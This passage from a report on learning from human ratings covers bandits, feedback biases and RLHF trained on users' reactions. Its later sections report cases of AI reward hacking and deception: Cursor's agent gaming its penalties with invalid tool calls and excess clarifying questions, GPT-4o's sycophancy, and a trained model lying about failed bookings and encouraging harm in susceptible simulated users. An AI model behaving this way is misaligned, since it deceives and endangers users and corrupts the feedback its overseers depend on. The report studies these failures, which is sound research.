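| 20 | 21 | 0.11 | 26% |
| 100 | 101 | 0.05 | 8% |

A better analysis of the same ratings would not help much. The urn makes every order of a given set of ratings equally likely, so the order contains no extra information about quality. Tang and Ho show that the total information about quality stays below a fixed limit however many ratings arrive. They conclude that no bandit algorithm can make average regret shrink to zero in this model.

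Their two-stage policy avoids this problem by hiding past ratings from the first $T^\alpha$ of $T$ users and running ordinary UCB on those users' reports. It then gives everyone else the item it chose most often. With $\alpha = 3/4$, the policy hides ratings from 1,000 of 10,000 users, and its regret bound grows like $T^{0.625}$, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes that users who see no past ratings report honestly, and the researchers present the policy as a toy example.

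### Do people anchor on their own earlier scores?

In both models, each new user sees an item's public record, but nobody in the forty-user app sees anyone else's scores. Ana may remember her own scores, but treating her memory like a public record extends the theory and needs separate evidence.

Some evidence instead shows people's judgements moving away from earlier ones. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) describes an older experiment on moral judgement. People rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as more evil if they had just judged the theft of a hotel towel than if they had just judged the use of guns on striking workers.

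Vinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2.2 million Yelp reviews and more than four million Amazon reviews. Relative to the reviewer's average, a rating was about 0.16 stars lower for each extra star in that person's previous rating. The effect faded over several reviews.

Much of this may be an artefact. The reviewer's average includes the previous rating, so a high previous rating makes the current one look low by comparison. For someone with only two reviews, the measure is the second rating minus the first, which falls as the first rises even if the two are unrelated. A rough calculation from the published numbers of observations gives an artefact about as large as the reported effect. The artefact would also fade at longer gaps, because people with few reviews drop out of those comparisons. The researchers compared their results with shuffled reviews, but shuffling can remove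 the artefact as well as a real effect. They also point out that someone who has had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully.

Studies in which people repeatedly report how they feel are closer to the app's situation. *Anchoring biases affect repeated scores of thermal, moisture, tactile and comfort sensations* compared scores given every five minutes during exercise with scores given at a single time point. The repeated scores for heat, wetness and discomfort were higher. The paper attributes this to anchoring on earlier scores, though frequent questions might also make people notice their discomfort more.

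First reports can also be unusual. The review *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes several studies in which people's early reports were higher than later ones for no apparent reason, with small to medium effects in one set of four studies. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found that both the average and the variability of diary answers differed between the first day and a week later. But *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no initial elevation. Where ratings do start high and then fall, a learner could mistake the drop for satiation and temporarily withhold a message that people still enjoy as much as ever.

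So people's history can affect their reports, but in no consistent direction. These studies also don't show that past scores influence new ones more as they accumulate, which the urn model requires. An app could test this by asking half its users to score a message from the start and the other half to begin after they have seen it ten times. It would then improve the message for everyone. If past scores hold back new ones, scores should rise more slowly among the users who scored from the start.

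### Judging the learner by its recent performance

People may also rate an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

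The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour, so the feedback had no effect on it. In the third and last round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. The table shows the average feedback people gave for the dog's first step in that round. This feedback depended on what they had seen earlier.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback for the same step in round three |
|---|---|
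| Worse (crossed the forbidden squares) | +9.8 |
| The same | −18.3 |
| Better (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback measures an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the learner's current policy $\pi$ would do on average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward expected from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onward.

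The experiment fits this formula only partly. A dog that behaves as usual has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. A dog that gets worse should receive the lowest feedback, but it scored higher than the steady dog. That difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers had told people in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have shaped their expectations. The results are good evidence that recent behaviour matters, but weaker evidence that people judge by this exact formula.

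The consequences for a learner are easiest to see with three actions worth 2, 5 and 8 in a single context. If people score by advantage, the feedback depends on what the learner usually does:

| Learner usually picks | Feedback for the 2 | Feedback for the 5 | Feedback for the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| The 5 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| The 8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

A learner that averages all feedback for an action would mix scores from different rows. It might still value the middle action because of positive feedback it received when the learner was worse. The best action's feedback also falls from 6 to 0 as the learner adopts it, and a bandit could wrongly attribute that drop to the person getting bored with the action.

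Within each row, however, the differences between actions are correct. The learner's usual performance acts as a moving baseline, like the changing step counts that action-centring cancels. The algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, called COACH, cancels it in a similar way. Write $\omega$ for the parameters of the policy, $f$ for the feedback and $\alpha$ for the size of each update. In a bandit, COACH makes the change

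$$\Delta\omega = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\omega \pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}.$$

Positive feedback makes the chosen action more likely in that context. Dividing by $\pi(a \mid x)$ compensates for the fact that the learner updates common actions more often. If every score also includes an amount $v(x)$ that does not depend on the action, its average contribution to the update is

$$\alpha\, v(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\omega \pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \alpha\, v(x)\, \nabla_\omega \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) = 0,$$

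because the probabilities always add up to one.

In a simulated grid with advantage feedback, COACH did better than Q-learning, a standard method for MDPs, and TAMER, which treats feedback as an estimate of a fixed reward. TAMER never improved in 29% of its runs. When the simulated feedback on each action was instead based on a fixed standard, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

A robot test shows how TAMER can go wrong. The researchers gave the robot many rewards for staying still near a ball, then rewarded it for moving towards a cylinder. When it correctly stayed still in front of both, they gave it one smaller reward. This was below TAMER's estimate for staying still, so the estimate fell and the robot moved forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, but the only trainer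 was one of the researchers.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm* that COACH can learn a suboptimal policy when the task gives less weight to later rewards, because COACH ignores that discount. They also propose a corrected version. The problem doesn't arise in bandits, where a decision has no later steps to discount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

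Recent bandit research does not always allow for this kind of feedback. In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025) use expert feedback when the learner's uncertainty is high, but they simulate experts who are right with a fixed probability, regardless of the learner's earlier actions.

Even if COACH's assumption is right, advantage feedback doesn't measure how good the learner is overall. In the table, a learner that always picks the worst action receives zero, just like one that always picks the best. An app whose users score it this way could improve a lot while its average rating stays flat. Ordinary users also may not judge an app the way these participants judged a dog they were supposed to be training.

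### People who are still finding out what they like

People can also mislead a learner because they don't yet know their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models this with a person and a robot working on the same bandit problem. In each round, the person requests an action, and the robot takes either that action or another. The person experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the requests.

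If people know what they like and make only occasional mistakes, the robot can choose the activity they have requested most often, and its total regret will stay below a fixed limit. This strategy can fail when people are still learning what they like. Suppose a man knows that he enjoys stretching 50% of the time but doesn't know that he would enjoy walking 70% of the time. He dislikes his first walk because it rains, so he requests stretching from then on. His requests make it look as if he prefers stretching, so the robot keeps choosing it, and he never learns that he would enjoy walking more.

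The robot can help by occasionally choosing a walk anyway. Chan and colleagues prove that this works if people most often request whatever has gone best for them so far. If the robot keeps trying every action, but less and less often, and otherwise does what people have requested most often, its average regret goes to zero.

People who choose well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an action after a good experience and switches after a bad one never stops making mistakes, but the robot can tell from each request whether the last round went well. In simulations with four actions and 50 rounds, a person following this rule had a regret of 3.5 with a trained robot's help, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

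The robot needs a reasonable model of how people learn. When simulated people usually chose the action that had worked best so far, a robot with the correct model added 2.13 units of reward over 50 rounds. A robot that assumed they already knew their preferences reduced their reward by 3.95, and one that assumed they used Thompson sampling reduced it by 2.18. The study used only simulated people and assumed fixed tastes, so extra walks could help people discover how much they like walking but could never make them tired of it.

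### What each remedy can identify

| Remedy | What it can identify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings | Quality without the influence of other people's ratings | The effect of the rater's own memory |
| Paired comparisons | Which of two experiences was better | Whether either was worth having |
| Repeated reference items | A change in how someone uses the scale | Whether the reference item has become boring |
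| An explicit model of the rater | The true ranking or quality, if the model is right | Whether the model is right |

Blind ratings are the most direct remedy for herding. A platform could hide past ratings from a small random share of users permanently, not just at the start, to detect changes in an item's quality. Comparing these users' ratings with everyone else's would also show how strongly past ratings influence people. For feedback that depends on the learner's recent performance, the equivalent is to ask a new person to judge a single action without seeing what came before. The person has to be new because Ana may remember her previous scores even if the app hides them.

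Paired comparisons cancel anything that shifts both scores equally, including a rater's harshness and a gradual change in standards. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, point out that such comparisons are hard to use when items appear briefly, one after another. Ana would have to compare today's walk with one she remembers from yesterday. The app also couldn't learn from her answer whether either suggestion was better than making none.

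Large grading programmes often use reference items. Wang and Pananjady cite the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, whose graders occasionally receive calibration essays and get feedback if their scores deviate. An unchanged sample message could serve as a reference item for Ana's ratings. Suppose her score for walking suggestions falls from 7 to 5, while her score for the sample message falls from 6 to 4.5. If her use of the scale changed equally for both, only 0.5 points of the decline in her score for walking suggestions are real. But if she has grown bored with the sample message, more of that decline may be real.

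Answers to other questions can also serve as a reference for detecting changes in how people report. *Measurement bias detection with Kronecker product restricted models for multivariate longitudinal data* used several measures of patients' health on 13 occasions. At the same level of overall impairment, patients reported less and less pain over the first four weeks after treatment, then stable pain. They may have changed how they rated pain, or the treatment may have relieved pain faster than their other problems. The method can't detect a change in reporting that affects every answer equally, because that would look like a change in health.

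Wang and Pananjady build an explicit model in which a score depends on an item's position in the sequence and its rank among the items so far. Suppose a judge sees four performances and estimates where each will finish, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A reasonable estimate for a performance that ranks $r$-th from the bottom among the first $t$ is $r/(t+1)$. If the best performance comes first, then the worst, then the third best and then the second best, the scores are:

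| Order of appearance | True place | Rank from the bottom so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Best | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Second | Worst | 1 of 2 | 0.33 |
| Third | Third best | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | Second best | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

The raw scores put the last performance ahead of the best one. The algorithm corrects this by inserting each new item into the ranking at the place that corresponds to its score. The last score, 0.60, corresponds to second place out of four, so the last performance goes just below the first, which makes the full ranking correct. However, the method recovers only a ranking and assumes that each item appears once and has a fixed quality. A bandit shows the same message many times, and people's enjoyment of it may really change.

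Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, also try to remove the influence of recent judgements from each new one. Mozer, Link and Pashler (2011), in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, do this without knowing the correct answers. Vinson and colleagues note that researchers had developed such models only for simple perceptual tasks, so developers would first have to test them on the kind of ratings their app collects.

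An app that counts steps as well as asking for scores can also check the scores against the step count. If Ana's scores fall but suggestions still make her walk just as much, her standards may have changed. She could also be enjoying the walks less, and the step count would not show which explanation is right.

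## Language models trained on ratings from returning users

A chatbot's language model first learns to write by predicting text. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the people who give these ratings use the same chatbot every day.

### Preference training as a bandit

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic training loop, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. This is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context, the whole response is the action and the rating is the reward. The language model is the policy, because it gives every possible response a probability.

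People can't rate responses fast enough for this loop, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores to fit

$$P(\text{annotator picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

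If one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that annotators will pick it 73% of the time. Ana's harshness cancels out in such comparisons. In the next stage, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the language model answers prompts from a training set, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights.

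A conversation is closer to an MDP than to a bandit, since each answer affects what the user says next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During reinforcement learning, Meta held the conversation so far fixed and trained the model only on its next response. This makes the training problem a bandit even under Murphy's strict definition, because no response affects a later prompt.

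The reward can be based on ratings from paid annotators, who judge each new version of the model, or from users, whose reactions to the product are used in later updates. The table compares both with a frozen reward model, which does not change during a training run.

| Assumption | Frozen reward model | Paid annotators | Returning users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same response always has the same expected reward | Holds | Fails if their standards shift | Fails if they get bored, attached or persuaded |
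| Actions do not alter later contexts | Holds if the prompts are fixed | Mostly holds if developers choose the prompts | Fails, because answers affect what people ask next |
| Noise is independent | Holds, because repeated scores are identical | Fails, because each person rates many responses | Fails, because heavy users react many times |
| Feedback is prompt | Holds | Usually holds | Often late or missing |

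### What a frozen reward model leaves unsolved

Freezing the reward model avoids most of the problems described in this report for the length of one training run. Its scores arrive immediately, and it gives a joke the same score however often the joke is repeated, while a returning user may tire of it. But the frozen model also preserves any mistakes in the ratings it learned from, and the learner can exploit those mistakes because they don't average out over repeated scoring.

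Training against a reward model can push a language model towards responses that the reward model cannot score reliably. Nie and colleagues concluded that this had happened with the twelfth version of Meta's model. In reward-model comparisons, it beat the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal traffic. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

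A frozen reward model also goes out of date. Meta trained one on ratings up to September 2024, and it correctly predicted annotators' choices in that month's interactive chats 61% of the time. On the next three batches, from October to December, its accuracy was between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing.

Nie and colleagues attribute the poor results on new chats to changes in the conversations. Drift in the annotators' standards could look similar, but it seems less likely. They kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, and the December reward model, trained on all the batches, was right 64% of the time on the September chats. If annotators had reversed their earlier preferences, training on the later ratings should have made the model worse at predicting the September ones.

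New versions of a model change the conversations that people have with it. When Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from older versions, the first had 10.6% more engagement per active user. A fixed prompt set therefore keeps the contexts stable during training but makes them less like the prompts the model will receive in use.

### Do annotators' standards shift?

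Few studies have followed the same annotators over repeated sessions, and most measure inconsistency, which may or may not be drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between pairs of responses after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, stable preferences would produce the same agreement if people reported the wrong preference 20% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$), so the result does not show that anyone's standards changed.

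In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated very similar exchanges more than once in PRISM, the dataset used to test PEARL. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that people often have no real preference about such a reply and make up a score because the task requires one. But people in PRISM often saw several replies together, so a greeting's score may also have depended on the other replies shown with it.

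In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent annotators gave dangerous prompts lower harm ratings. The rating scale may explain part of this link, because someone who gives every dangerous prompt the maximum score is automatically consistent. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the paper leaves open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

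Studies of other labelling tasks offer clearer signs of drift:

- *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label text from research papers. One of them marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day, with no trend within either batch. The items came in random order, so the shift should have affected all types of text about equally.
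- *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled 3,565 tweets in eight batches. An agreement score with a maximum of 1 fell by more than 0.32 over the project. It was 0.98 for tweets that the annotators labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Annotators who work at the same moment may also be conferring, so time alone may not explain the gap.

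Fatigue within one sitting seems a smaller problem. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found no loss of quality in preference ratings over sessions of up to an hour. Reliability for text was still only nearly good with about nine raters per item, which implies roughly 0.24 for a single rater.

A developer could separate drift from noise by hiding the same comparisons in every batch and checking whether each person's answers shift in one direction, since random errors go both ways. In the study of research papers, 80 hidden repeats per person were too few to confirm the jump seen in the overall rate, so such a check needs many more.

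### Why developers learn from live reactions

Users' reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' priorities. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested three versions on users.

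| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Training credited the heart to the last message, so the model learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. A score given after several activity suggestions can be credited to the latest one in the same way.

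Han and colleagues tested each version on at least a million prompts and calculated their p-values as if the prompts were independent. But some users send many prompts and often give hearts. If each person sent ten prompts and the within-person correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.45. The p-value for the 9.7% gain would then rise from 0.034 to about 0.08, though the 28% gain would still be statistically significant.

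Programmers give feedback much more often. Cursor, a code editor, suggests a user's next edit, which the user can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

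on average, so the model should make it only when $p$ is above 25%. The updates need data from the model currently in use, and the company can release a new version and collect that data within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but saw fewer unwanted ones. This benefit does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The reward still does not account for delayed effects, such as programmers no longer reading suggestions after a run of bad ones.

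Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, and now releases a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, and that live data makes simulating the person unnecessary. In live tests, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

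Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This is another case of missing feedback, but here the model controlled which feedback was missing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

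### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

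The checks before release missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the small group of users in an A/B test, who liked it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, so part of the test repeated the signal that training had rewarded.

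OpenAI did not attribute the episode to returning users in either of its accounts. The earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That would be consistent with people liking flattery less over time, but OpenAI published no ratings that tracked the same users. The same failure could occur if every rating came from a new person, as long as people tend to rate agreement highly.

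OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

A rating can rise because the service improved or because the model influenced the person giving it. Training rewards both, so it favours whichever raises ratings more easily. Suppose a booking tool fails. A chatbot that reports the error gets a thumbs-down, while one that claims success gets a thumbs-up because the user doesn't yet know that there is no booking.

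In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated conversations of one or two turns. The researchers repeatedly trained the model towards the well-rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones.

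Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to lie about failed bookings, agree with extreme political views, and leave out the risks when users asked about harmful actions. In simulated therapy, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after such training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving the other users appropriate advice.

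This is how a contextual bandit should behave. Suppose susceptible users give an average reward of 1 for encouragement and 0.3 for good advice, while everyone else gives an average of 0 for encouragement and 0.8 for good advice.

| Policy | Average reward with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.020 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.804 |

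Being few protects susceptible users only if the model can't distinguish them from other users. The average rises by 0.014, so an A/B test that measured only the average would show a slight improvement.

The researchers tried two main safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

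Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the instructions that made them easy to exploit. Their experiments therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many people give it. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about who will judge a response, though it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Whose preferences should count?

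The simulated therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, but a system can also change what people want, which is a harder problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that a person's reward function, $R_\theta$, can change. Here $\theta$ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can affect.

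In one of their examples, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 at first and at +100 once he believes them, while showing nothing is worth zero. Over three rounds of conspiracy theories, the ratings he gives at the time add up to $-100+100+100 = 100$, whereas his original values would give a total of −300. A system that maximises the ratings he gives at the time will therefore convert him.

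Minimizing policy regret would not prevent this, because Bob's higher ratings after his conversion would count as a gain. Planning ahead also helps an app that could benefit from changing its users. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change its users if their ratings are higher on average afterward.

Ignoring the future also causes problems. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a high reward today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and a system that optimizes only one round ahead does not account for that loss of trust. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

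| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
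| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system may not influence them | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic | The person now, with no regard for later rounds | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer chooses | The designer has to decide which version is right |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become | May allow only inaction |

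Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to either the final or the myopic objective, depending on how one interprets RLHF. Retraining the reward model on new ratings may not help, because once Bob is a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

Mathematics alone can't determine the choice. A tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to enjoy reading could fit the same numbers as the app that converts Bob, and most people would approve of the tutor. The researchers are cautiously optimistic that systems can still make acceptable choices, since people manage to help each other without settling this question.

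Real chatbots can influence at least one relevant preference. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next emotional conversation. People made that choice immediately afterwards, so the experiments didn't test whether the change lasts.

### Do the proposed safeguards work?

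Cursor's engineers argue that real users expose reward hacking because they are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't. Users are less likely to expose flattery, since those in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model. Even at Cursor, engineers learned through monitoring that the model was asking too many clarifying questions.

Meta limits the influence of user reactions. Nie and colleagues found that people tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer or a friendly farewell, but not to a useful clarifying question. They therefore used predicted reactions only to help select training examples, and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward. They also aimed to keep each new version's reward-model win rate below 65%. The three versions after the failed one met this limit and engagement improved again, but one failure is little evidence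 for an exact threshold.

Meta judged those versions in seven-day tests, which may be too short. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

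People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Both groups followed the same schedule, so fading enthusiasm for the study would not by itself have narrowed the gap. The warm and cold versions had similar helpfulness ratings throughout, so a general change in how people used the scale is also unlikely to explain it.

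The fitted gap is still about 9.6 points at the fifth session, so a one-week test would have missed most of the decline. Comparing a new version with last month's ratings would not replace a longer test, because *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions in every condition.

Longer tests would help with OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the choice of measure matters. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warm versions of the chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they found the chatbot less engaging. Four weeks of use brought no detectable improvement in their psychological or social health. Han and colleagues suggest retention (whether users come back) as a future training signal, but a model trained on retention could score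 well by making people attached to it.
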